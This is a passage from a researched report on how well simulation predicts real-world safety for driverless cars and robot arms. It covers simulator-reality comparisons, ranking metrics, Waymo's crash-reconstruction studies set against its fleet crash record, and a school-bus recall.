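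Jamie Shotton, chief scientist of the driverless-car company Wayve, told the article's reporter that a 99.7% match was a strong result but that its significance was unclear without technical details. The most useful details would be the errors in the worst snippets and a pass/fail table for the snippets in which the real truck nearly crashed.

### One small car in four kinds of test

An experiment with a small car indoors shows that totals can be misleading. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran two driving systems around tracks marked on the floor, with obstacles to avoid. One used a neural network to turn camera images directly into driving commands. The other used lidar to locate obstacles and then planned a path around them.

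Both systems went through four kinds of tests. In pure simulation, everything was virtual. In the vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the real car moved, but its software received simulated sensor data. In mixed reality, the real car used its real sensors, and a program inserted virtual obstacles into the sensor data. The last set of tests used the real car, real sensors and real obstacles. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

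| System and course | Failures in simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, hard course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
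| Lidar, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The columns add up to 5 failures in 29 simulated runs (17%) and 7 in 29 real ones (24%). Every simulated failure was a false alarm and the simulator missed all the real failures, even though the two rates are reasonably close. On the easy and hard courses alone, the car failed 5 times in simulation and 4 times in reality. If all of these failures counted as collisions, the simulator would meet a criterion like Waymo's, which requires at least as many collisions in simulation as on the track.

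Some of the differences could be due to chance. If simulation and reality had the same failure rate, a split as uneven as 4 of 8 against 0 of 8 would occur about 8% of the time, and one as uneven as 5 of 5 against 0 of 5 would occur less than 1% of the time.

To find the cause of the lidar system's failures, the researchers gave its planner the exact positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs on the hard course, so the fault lay in perception. The fault had not appeared in simulation because the simulated lidar data were too clean. The simulator also reproduced the car's movement inaccurately, and with the same throttle commands the simulated car travelled 30% further than the real one. The vehicle-in-the-loop tests corrected the movement by using a real car, but this was not enough, because the camera system still failed all five runs on the hard course when it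 received simulated images.

Mixed reality gave the same number of failures as reality in all six rows, but this result comes from 29 runs of a toy-sized car. According to the survey, results from small vehicles may not carry over to full-size ones. The inserted obstacles are also simulated, so the method could miss a failure that depends on how the sensors register a real obstacle.

Waabi's *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety* describes a full-size version, in which a real truck drives on a track while a program adds simulated road users to its sensor data. The truck can hit a virtual car at full speed without harming anyone, which allows tests of collisions with other vehicles that Waymo could not stage with mannequins. Each test still takes a real truck and real time, so the number of runs will remain small compared with the billions of miles that companies report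 from pure simulation.

### When simulators disagree

A second simulator costs far less than a test track, so some researchers compare simulators with each other instead. The survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues cites work in which the same driver-assistance system behaved differently in different simulators. Sorokin and colleagues found that fewer than half of the failures from one simulator also occurred in the others. If the same scenario ends in failure in one simulator but not in another, at least one of the two results is wrong.

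Agreement is harder to interpret. The survey describes a method called digital siblings, which combines the predictions of several simulators. Its developers checked the combined predictions against a digital twin of a scaled-down vehicle, which is also a simulation. The survey concludes that the reported benefits of using several simulators do not show that agreement between them implies agreement with physical tests. The small-car experiment provides a counterexample. On the hard course, pure simulation and the vehicle-in-the-loop test, which used the same simulated images, both wrongly predicted that the camera system would fail every time.

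Disagreement between simulators can still help testers decide how to use limited track time. If they can manage only 25 runs a day, they will probably learn more from scenarios on which two simulators disagree than from ones the controller passes easily in both. But those runs won't expose errors that the simulators share. To measure how often the controller passes a scenario in both simulators but fails it in reality, testers would also have to track-test a random sample of the scenarios on which the simulators agree.

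## Robot tests run both in simulation and in the physical world

When a robot arm fails to pick up a can, usually nobody gets hurt, so researchers can let real robots fail hundreds of times and compare the results with simulation. Some published comparisons include more than a thousand real trials, whereas Fremont and colleagues did 23 track runs at GoMentum. But most of the robot trials measure whether the robot completed its task, which it can do and still injure someone.

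### Why robots are hard to simulate

A robot arm has to touch things, which a driverless car mostly tries to avoid. Suppose a gripper squeezes a 400-gram mug from both sides with a force of 5 newtons. Friction can support up to 2 × μ × 5 newtons, where μ is the coefficient of friction. The mug weighs 3.9 newtons, so the mug slips if μ is below 0.39. A simulator that sets μ at 0.5 will show a secure grip, but if the real mug is wet and μ is 0.3, the robot will drop it.

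Simulators also have to approximate physical contact. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated test scenes for two common research robots. One standard method of calculating contact let solid objects sink into each other during grasps, so the team switched to another.

A robot's motors lag behind their commands. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 5 centimetres during a delay of a tenth of a second, enough to miss a handle or reach a person's hand. When the SIMPLER team copied the real robot's stiffness and damping settings into the simulator, the simulated arm missed a can that the real one had picked up. The team then tuned the settings until the simulated arm followed the real arm's recorded movements.

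Cloth, cables and liquids are hard to simulate because they change shape as the robot handles them, so SIMPLER's scenes consist largely of rigid objects. People are even harder to simulate because they are soft and move unpredictably, and researchers cannot run repeated collisions with them to check the simulator.

### Three kinds of simulator

A physics simulator calculates movement from equations for masses, joints and contacts. SIMPLER uses one and makes its images more realistic by placing photographs of real rooms behind the simulated robot. This works only if the camera stays still, so it doesn't work for the many robots with a camera on the wrist.

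*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead reconstructs a real room from a two- to five-minute video. Its software represents the room as many small coloured disks, so it can draw the room from any angle. It also extracts solid surfaces so that a physics simulator can calculate collisions. Creating a new scene takes less than an hour. The scene's appearance comes from the real room, but the contact settings are the simulator's defaults and users estimate the objects' masses.

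A world model generates the camera images directly. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind further trained the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings (*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, 2025). Given the first images from four cameras and the robot's planned movements, it predicts the images that follow, so nobody has to build a model of a soft toy or a human hand. However, the generated video may violate physics. In one example, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

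In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that realistic images can conceal physical errors. They also argue that the value of a simulated evaluation depends on how independent the world model is of the controller being tested. The scenes in DeepMind's first set of tests resembled the training data of both the controllers and the video model, so the two may share blind spots.

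### Ranking controllers

Developers mostly want to know which of several controllers is best, so researchers check whether the simulator puts them in the right order. They use three main measures:

- Pearson's correlation, r, shows how closely the simulated and real success rates follow a straight line. A perfect match gives 1.
- Spearman's correlation compares only the ranks. It is ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of controllers and d is the difference between a controller's simulated and real ranks.
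- The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) also takes into account how much a wrong ranking matters. For each controller, researchers find the wrongly ordered rival whose real success rate differs most from its own. They then average these differences over all the controllers, counting zero for any that has no such rival.

In one SIMPLER task, three controllers had to put a carrot on a plate. On the real robot, the first succeeded in 25% of trials, the second in 8.3% and the third in none. In simulation, the second did slightly better than the first. Those two controllers therefore each have a rank violation of 0.167, the difference between their real success rates, and the third has none. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) is the average of the three values, 0.111.

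All three measures can be perfect even when the simulated success rates are wrong. If a simulator halved every success rate, r and ρ would still be 1 and the MMRV would be 0. To detect this, researchers have to compare the simulated and real rates directly.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares SIMPLER with two other physics simulators, VLA-Arena and REALM. It tests controllers that turn camera images and written instructions into movements, and changes the lighting, layout, wording or objects to see what makes the controllers fail.

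| Simulator | Controllers | Tasks | Real trials | Agreement with reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER (2024) | 7 | 8 | About 1,500 | Average r of 0.92 for six controllers on three kinds of task |
| PolaRiS (2025) | 4 types | 6 | 20 per controller and task | Average r of 0.9; 0.81 on the worst task |
| Veo (2025) | 8 | 5 | More than 1,600 | r of 0.86 for one controller across four kinds of change to the scene |
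| SIMPLER, VLA-Arena and REALM (2026) | 5 | 9 | 1,115 | Average ρ of 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70 |

SIMPLER did much worse in 2026 than in its developers' own tests. The measures, robots and tasks differ, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, a simulator that ranks one generation of controllers well may not do so for the next. Jain and colleagues found LIBERO, a popular simulation benchmark, even less informative. Nearly all their controllers scored 90–95% on it, although their performance on the real robot ranged from poor to good. Ctrl-World, an open-source video world model, also misranked the controllers, with an MMRV of 0.22.

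With so few controllers, a high correlation can be due to chance. A random ranking of five controllers would give ρ of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time. Some researchers get more data points by pooling tasks. *H2RBench* (2026), for example, calculates its correlations over 16 combinations of training method and task. But pooling can make a simulator look better than it is, because a task that is easy both in simulation and in the physical world raises the correlation even if the simulated results don't distinguish better controllers from worse ones.

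The 2026 comparison also examined which changes hurt performance most. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects hurt it most, followed by new layouts. REALM gave the same order. In VLA-Arena, new layouts hurt performance far more than unfamiliar objects did. The SIMPLER tests did not include unfamiliar objects.

Brief retraining on simulated data makes the rankings more accurate. It raised REALM's average ρ from 0.70 to 0.875, and Jain and colleagues found that PolaRiS could not rank controllers reliably without it. They traced most of the problem to appearance. When they gave a controller simulated images while the real arm moved, its success fell by about 25%, whereas real images combined with simulated movement caused no drop. The drawback for a safety claim is that the simulated results apply to the retrained controller, which goes into service only if the developer deploys it.

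### The right order with the wrong failure rates

SIMPLER's drawer-opening test ranked all six controllers correctly, with an MMRV of 0 and an r of 0.98. The failure rates were much less accurate:

| Controller | Real failures | Simulated failures | Simulated rate divided by real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1, fully trained | 18.5% | 39.9% | 2.2 |
| RT-1, 15% of training | 29.6% | 53.7% | 1.8 |
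| RT-1-X | 48.1% | 70.4% | 1.5 |
| RT-2-X | 66.7% | 84.3% | 1.3 |
| Octo-Base | 85.2% | 99.1% | 1.2 |
| RT-1, start of training | 100% (stopped early) | 100% | 1.0 |

A full set of real trials was only 27 per controller, so chance may explain part of any one difference. But the simulator overstated the failure rate of every controller that succeeded at least once, and the relative error was largest for the best one. A simulator with an error of 20 percentage points is still good enough for choosing between controllers that fail 20% and 80% of the time, but it is useless for estimating a failure rate of one in a million.

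A simulator can also understate how often a robot fails. In drawer-closing tests, RT-1-X failed in 26% of real trials but only 11% of simulated ones.

Another SIMPLER experiment shows that a simulator can still rank controllers well when its physics is inaccurate. Li, Hsu and colleagues varied the weight of an empty can from 10 to 80 grams and the gripper's friction by a factor of eight. The MMRV stayed at 0.031 throughout, while such changes altered success rates by up to 15%. A developer choosing between controllers therefore doesn't need to measure the friction of every object. But errors in friction can distort an estimated failure rate, and a good ranking does not reveal them.

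DeepMind's video model also ranked controllers well and underestimated their success rates. If the error were the same for every controller and task, a few real trials would be enough to correct it.

### Adding a few real trials to many simulated ones

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, propose such a correction, which they call SureSim. Testers draw n + N situations at random from those the robot is meant to handle. They simulate all of them, then choose n at random to repeat on the real robot. The estimate of the real average is

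μ̂ = (1/(n + N)) Σ f(Xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))

where f(Xᵢ) is the simulated score in situation i and Yᵢ is the real one. The first sum covers all the situations and the second only the n real ones. The second term corrects the simulator's average error, much as control variates do. Unlike the usual control-variate intervals, SureSim's have a guaranteed confidence level even with few trials.

Badithela and colleagues took a controller trained only to put a tomato on a plate and tested whether it could do the same with other objects. It scored 1 for completing the task and received partial credit for getting partway, such as 0.5 for a successful grasp. They tested 60 real objects from five starting positions each, and simulated those objects plus 700 others. The average score was 0.246 in reality and 0.188 in the matching simulations, a difference of 0.058. Adding this correction to the average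 over all the simulations, about 0.175, gives an estimated real-world average of 0.233.

Combining simulated and real tests gave a 90% confidence interval 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for the real tests alone. Overall, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by 20–25%. That is useful for a laboratory, but the interval is still wide, running from roughly 0.15 to 0.31.

Running more simulated trials soon stops helping. For a second controller, Badithela and colleagues increased the number of simulated trials to 50,000 by reusing the same objects, but the interval stopped narrowing at around 5,000. By then the uncertainty came almost entirely from the 60 paired trials. This controller's average scores were nearly identical, at 0.825 in reality and 0.820 in simulation, but the correlation between real and simulated scores on individual trials was only 0.59. The simulated score typically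 missed the real one by about 0.3, and most of these errors cancelled out in the average.

When the same controller faced only the easier starting positions, its real score rose to 0.983 and SureSim gave no improvement. The correlation between simulated and real results was about zero, because the real robot almost always succeeded and the simulator could not predict the few failures. A controller ready for service would probably pose the same problem. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same kind of estimator with reconstructed scenes, which may improve the correlation, but the number of paired trials still limits the precision.

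Badithela and colleagues adjusted the simulated lighting until the controller performed as well as possible. That is sensible if poor images were holding the controller back, and the paired trials correct the average. But anyone who based a safety claim on the simulator without those trials would risk false confidence.

Suppose a company claims that its warehouse arm seriously injures someone at most once in 10 million picks. Even if simulation and reality agreed on injuries in all 60 paired trials, the upper bound on their disagreement rate under the rule of three would be 5%, which is 500,000 times the claimed injury rate. Reducing that bound to one in 10 million would take 30 million real picks without a disagreement. At one pick a minute, that would take one robot 57 years, or 300 robots about ten weeks. A large warehouse company could run that many picks, but people would have to work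 as close to the robots as they would in normal service, which would expose them to the risk the company was trying to measure.

### Success at a task and absence of harm

Success rates from simulation are easy to confuse with those from real work. For example, one company might report that a general-purpose language model succeeded in 60 of 100 episodes with a simulated humanoid, while another reports that a physical humanoid packed car parts in a factory with 95% success.

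The first figure would show how well the language model can control a robot in one simulator. If the episodes were independent, its 95% confidence interval would be about 50% to 70%, and that interval would apply only to those simulated tasks. The second figure would show that a robot can do a particular job in a real factory. If the robots, controllers and tasks all differ, the 35-point difference does not measure the reality gap.

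Neither figure would measure rare injuries. A 95% success rate means one failure in 20 attempts. If the robot drops a part, that failure costs money but isn't dangerous. A robot could pack every part correctly and still hit a worker who reached into the bin.

The scoring in PolaRiS shows how a task score can hide harm. When the task is to move a cup of coffee onto a cutting board, the robot earns one point for reaching the cup, one for picking it up and one for putting it on the board. A robot that picks up the cup and throws it at someone scores two out of three, the same as one that sets it down beside the board.

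In the real-world tests for SIMPLER, operators stopped after two drawer trials with the version of RT-1 from the start of training because they thought it might damage the robot. SIMPLER reports its real success rate as 0%, the same score that a robot that never moved would have received. In simulation, the same controller closed 28% of the drawers. A reader could not tell from that score that operators would stop the tests on a real robot.

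To measure harm, testers have to record things such as contact forces, the arm's speed near people and what the robot does with a knife. In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) describe a hypothetical controller that passes a large set of simulated tests and then makes unsafe contact when it runs on a real robot. The simulator had idealised how the gripper gives under pressure and assumed perfectly regular timing. They propose that a claim about deployment should be no stronger than the weakest evidence it depends on. By that rule, a thousand successful simulated picks add little to a claim about injuries if nobody has checked the simulated contact forces.

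### Predicted failures tested on hardware

Researchers can also use simulation to predict a failure and then test for it on a real robot. The SIMPLER team noticed in simulation that the controller Octo-Base was very sensitive to the colour of the robot's arm, and that another controller, RT-1-X, was less so. They then covered the real arm in gift-wrapping paper. Octo-Base's success rate at picking up a can fell from 29% to zero, and RT-1-X's fell from 76% to 52%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation calculated afterwards, because the prediction came first. However, the test measured task success, not safety.

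Choromanski and colleagues tested predictions about safety. They generated scenes that contained a hazard, with instructions that were ambiguous unless the robot understood the scene. An AI model discarded scenes that did not meet these conditions. They then ran a controller in a video model and looked for unsafe behaviour. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand while reaching for the block. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. The team rebuilt both scenes with physical props, and the real robot behaved unsafely in both.

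These results show that a video model can reveal real hazards before anyone stages them. But the team confirmed only two hazards, and presented them as examples without saying how many predictions they had tried to reproduce. Even if they had tried only these two, chosen at random, the 95% confidence interval for the share of predicted hazards that are real would extend down to 16%.

Both tests also began with a predicted hazard, so they could not reveal hazards that the video model failed to predict. Each simulated episode lasted eight seconds, so the model could not have shown a robot closing the laptop safely and then knocking the scissors onto someone's foot ten seconds later.

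## Predictions from simulation and the crash record of driverless fleets

A large taxi fleet can check a simulator in a way that paired tests cannot, because it meets dangerous situations as often as they really occur. If a company published simulated safety results while its fleet was still small, anyone can compare them with the crashes that followed. Waymo offers the best opportunity to do this because it published such results in 2020 and 2021 and, unlike most of its competitors, discloses its driverless mileage.

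### Waymo's software in 72 fatal crashes

In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) started from all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. Their employer, Waymo, ran its taxi service in the area. They obtained usable records for 92 crashes and dropped one because the road had changed. In the simulations, they did not replace motorcyclists, lorry drivers or drivers towing trailers, and they excluded crashes on roads with speed limits above 45 mph. That left 72 crashes and 91 drivers to replace.

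An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing who would use the results or why. Scanlon and colleagues then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software of February 2021. Of the 91 drivers, 52 were initiators, who made the first unexpected move, such as running a red light. The other 39 were responders, who had to react to that move.

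A car that obeys the speed limit might reach the junction a few seconds later than the original driver and miss the crash by luck. The researchers therefore adjusted the timing so that the two road users would collide if neither reacted. The other road user then continued without braking or swerving, even if the real person had tried to avoid the crash. The researchers ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

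As the initiator, the software avoided all 52 crashes. As the responder, it avoided 32 of 39 (82%) and reduced the severity of four more, all of which involved a vehicle turning left across the car's path. The software cut the impact speed only from 43 to 35 mph in one of these four, and from 39 to 13 mph in another. In the remaining three crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind, as in the original crash.

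The perfect score for initiators is limited evidence. The software avoided these crashes by staying in its lane, stopping at red lights and waiting for a gap before turning. A car designed to do those things will do them in a simulator unless its perception fails, and the simulated sensors always performed at their average level. The responder cases are a harder test, but with only 39 of them the 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 92%. The reconstructions also left out most of the surrounding traffic, which could have blocked the car's view.

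Assuming that the other person does not react is usually pessimistic, because real people often brake. But it excludes crashes that happen because people react badly to a driverless car, and collections of older crashes between human drivers can't include these either. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV driver who tried to get around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

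### The record through June 2026

On its safety page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It calculates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 95%. These figures imply that Waymo's cars had about three such crashes and human drivers would have had about 58. Because three is so few, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 85% to 99%, even if the human rate is exactly right. By the same comparison, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed.

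*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent study published in July 2026 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers. Until 2025, companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. To make the two comparable, the researchers read the company reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. After removing duplicates and incidents that did not qualify, they had 736 crashes from several companies, and judged 22% of them reportable or possibly reportable.

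Sixty-four of those crashes involved Waymo cars without a driver, over about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), that rate is 68% below the human rate. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. For injury crashes, the overall reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

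### Disputes over the human benchmark

Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, a much larger reduction than the 35% from IIHS. The two figures cover different years and kinds of crash, and they use different benchmarks. Teoh and colleagues used human crash rates for the whole urban area. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which are often dense and have more crashes. Its human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times its benchmark for Phoenix. Weighting by location is sound in principle, but it makes the result depend on a model of how risk varies from street to street.

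Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report. Without that correction, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the correction cannot explain most of the reduction. Waymo does not apply it to serious injuries or airbag crashes.

In Zipper (2026), *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Henry Liu of the University of Michigan objects that Waymo has driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. He also wants an unbiased analysis that does not depend on data the company chooses to release. Waymo replies that it publishes its crash and location data, and its benchmark leaves out freeways. The IIHS study, six months later, partly meets Liu's request but still relies on Waymo's mileage figures.

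Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, notes in the same article that Waymo's cars carry no passengers for about half of their California mileage, so fewer people are in them to get hurt. Waymo's best reply is that crashes in which an airbag deploys fell by the same 82%, since its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

The comparison also depends on which human drivers are included. The average for all drivers is the right standard for asking whether replacing today's drivers would reduce injuries. But it is a low standard, as Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* points out, because it includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

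### How well the simulations match the record

Scanlon and colleagues did not predict a crash rate, but their results imply one if everything else stays the same. The software avoided 84 of the 91 crashes, leaving 7.7%. Applied to the 58 serious crashes expected at the human rate, that gives about 4.5, compared with the three that occurred. The match also extends to most types of crash:

| Type of crash | Avoided in the Chandler simulations | Waymo's fleet compared with human drivers |
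|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 53 of 57 (93%) | 96% fewer injury crashes |
| Pedestrian | 16 of 16 | 93% fewer injury crashes |
| Cyclist | 4 of 4 | 86% fewer injury crashes |
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | 97% fewer injury crashes |
| Front-to-rear | 2 of 5 (40%) | 48% fewer injury crashes |
| Head-on | 3 of 3 | 9 airbag crashes, about 13 expected |

The front-to-rear result is the most informative because both the simulations and the crash record show a much smaller benefit for those crashes. Teoh and colleagues found the same pattern: Waymo's cars hit other vehicles from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. But anyone could have predicted this without a simulator, because a car that constantly monitors the road and obeys the rules will seldom run a red light or leave the road, and it can do little to avoid being hit from behind while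 stopped at a light.

The close match in the total is also weaker evidence than it looks, because three crashes are consistent with any expected number from about 1 to 8. A simulation in which the software avoided 86% or 98% of crashes would also have been consistent with the record. The match also comes from comparing fatal crashes in one Arizona city with serious and minor injuries in five metropolitan areas.

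A more basic problem is that the simulations cover only part of the rate:

real rate = human rate × share of human crashes that remain + rate of new crashes caused by the software

The Chandler study estimates the share in the first term but gives no information about the second term, while the fleet's record includes both. A simulator that overestimated crashes of the old kinds could therefore match the record if the software also caused new kinds of crash.

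An earlier Waymo study came closer to predicting a rate, but its figure was well above the driverless fleet's later rate. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix in 2019, almost all with a human supervisor. Whenever a supervisor took over, the researchers simulated what the software would have done otherwise, using models of how other road users would brake or swerve in response. Three real crashes and five simulated ones were severe enough to set off an airbag, a combined rate of about 1.3 per million miles. That is the same as Waymo's current human benchmark for Phoenix. The driverless fleet's later rate there was 0.30 per million miles, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

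The simulations may have been too pessimistic, or the software may have improved fourfold. The crash record can't be used to tell which, because it combines every release since driverless service began. Waymo argues that combining them is justified because smaller samples have less statistical power and most of the miles are recent. Koopman would instead "reset the odometer" after each major update. Waymo's approach is reasonable for judging whether the fleet has reduced injuries so far. But checking a simulation of the February 2021 software requires miles driven by that software, and there are far too few of them.

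The crash record also reflects help from remote staff, who advise the cars in confusing situations. Neither study was a pre-registered prediction, meaning a number published in advance along with the result that would prove it wrong. Waymo probably would not have expanded its fleet after poor simulation results, so there is no large fleet for testing whether poor results predict a poor crash record.

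### Deaths

Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes by the time they had driven about 127 million miles, one in San Francisco and one in Tempe, Arizona. Zipper reports that Waymo was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, calculated that this death rate per mile is higher than the average for American drivers, which is about one death per 80 million miles.

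Raifman and Koopman agree that the mileage is too low for a clear conclusion. Two crashes in 127 million miles are consistent with any rate from one per 18 million miles to one per 520 million. The comparison also mixes units, because the national figure counts deaths while the Waymo figure counts fatal crashes involving its cars. If three cars collide and one person dies, the national figure counts one death, but three vehicles were in a fatal crash. Counting vehicles for both would make the human rate higher.

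Waymo's category of serious injury or worse includes deaths, so at most about three of the crashes it counts through June 2026 can have been fatal. If nobody had died, 275 million miles would have been enough, and the fleet has now driven almost that far. With two deaths, the same calculation requires about 580 million miles. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison needs around 2 billion. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo (2026) reported in June, the fleet would take more than eight years to reach that distance.

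Waymo accepts that it cannot yet draw statistical conclusions about deaths alone from its fleet's record. When it discusses deaths on its safety page, it refers readers to the Chandler simulations instead. The simulations' predictions about deaths therefore cannot yet be checked against the fleet's record.

### A simulated human driver

The Chandler collection contains only fatal crashes, so it includes drivers who failed to avoid a collision but not those who met a similar left-turning car and stopped in time. Almost any competent replacement would therefore do better than the original responders. For a fairer comparison, Waymo uses the attentive-driver model from its release tests, called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"). It estimates when an alert driver would react to a surprising event and how that driver would then brake or steer. According to Waymo (2022), no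 real person maintains this level of performance.

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared Waymo's software with NIEON, a model of an alert driver, in 16 conflicts from Chandler. The software prevented 12 of the crashes and removed 93% of the serious injury risk, while NIEON prevented 10 and removed 84%. An alert person would therefore also have achieved most of the software's improvement over the original drivers in these conflicts. The software had a lower injury risk than NIEON in every case, but a difference of two prevented crashes is too small to show how large its advantage would be elsewhere.

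Waymo has also used a model of a human driver to assess a real collision. On 23 January 2026, one of its cars hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, and she reported minor injuries. In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo said that the girl came out from behind a tall SUV and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo also said that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) reports that the 14 mph figure came from the company's older model.

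The 14 mph figure depends heavily on the assumed reaction time, which Waymo did not give in its statement. If the car and the modelled human both brake at 8 metres per second squared, the human starts braking only about a quarter of a second later. A human who reacted a tenth of a second sooner than the model would have hit the child at under 12 mph. Nobody can check the estimate directly, because no human was driving.

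In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman makes a different objection, that NIEON measures how well a driver reacts once a hazard is visible, while a careful driver would have slowed down before the child appeared. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, noted that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough.

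The car's speed supports Koopman's point. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by federal crash investigators, the speed limit at the scene was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. Under constant braking, the distance needed is proportional to the drop in the square of the speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 17² − 6² = 253 units of distance, and stopping from 15 mph takes 15² = 225. If the car had been going 15 mph and had braked equally hard from the same place, it would have stopped before reaching her. A comparison that starts both drivers at 17 mph omits the effect of a lower starting speed.

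Missy Cummings, a former federal safety adviser, said in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that Waymo should release its video of the collision. That would let others see what the child was doing beforehand and judge how much warning a driver would have had.

In June 2026 Waymo introduced the Reference Driver, a model developed with Delft University of Technology. It continually updates its predictions of what other road users will do, and brakes, swerves or does both in response. Waymo (2026) says the model can also anticipate risks and avoid conflicts altogether, which is the ability that Koopman found missing from NIEON. The company has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can test this claim.

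The published evidence is narrower than that description. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025), the paper behind the model, compares it with human behaviour in three situations: a car ahead that brakes, an oncoming car that drifts across, and a car that fails to yield at an intersection. None involves a pedestrian, and Waymo's announcement gives no new estimate for the Santa Monica crash. Before using the model to judge a crash like that one, Waymo would need to show that the model slows down outside a school about as much as careful drivers do.

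## Road failures that testing before release did not prevent

Waymo's crash record shows how often its cars crash, but not why a particular defect was still in the software when it reached the road. Recall reports and official investigations sometimes explain this. For each failure, there are four possible answers to what simulation showed beforehand:

- The controller passed in simulation and then failed in reality.
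- Simulation showed the problem, and the company went ahead anyway.
- Nobody simulated the situation.
- The public record does not say.

A failure on the road does not prove that simulation tests missed the problem. The company may have simulated the same situation a thousand times, seen two failures and judged the risk acceptable.

### Waymo and school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights flash and its stop arm, a hinged sign on the side of the bus, is out. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped bus, crossed in front of it near children who were getting off, and turned left past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. It noted that Waymo's software was driving about two million miles a week, and thought similar incidents had likely already happened.

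Waymo explained the cause that December in a recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software has features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. These features caused no problems around school buses until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove on while the lights were still flashing.

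This kind of defect is easy to miss, because the older features had worked and the new prediction method may well have been more accurate on average. Only a test that combined the two could have revealed the problem, and it would have had to continue after the car stopped for the bus, since the car would have passed up to that point. The recall report does not describe any tests of the August release. Waymo's software had reached 100 million miles of driving in July, a month before that release, so those miles could not have revealed the defect.

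| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | A car slows to 5 mph for a bus and then drives on, the first case that Waymo later links to the defect |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a fix without waiting for its next regular release |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
| 20 November | Austin's school district complains of violations since Waymo's assurance of 5 November |
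| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |
| Mid-January 2026 | The district's count reaches 24 |
| 25 March | A Waymo car passes another Austin school bus while children are boarding |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a query into 2,895 vehicles |

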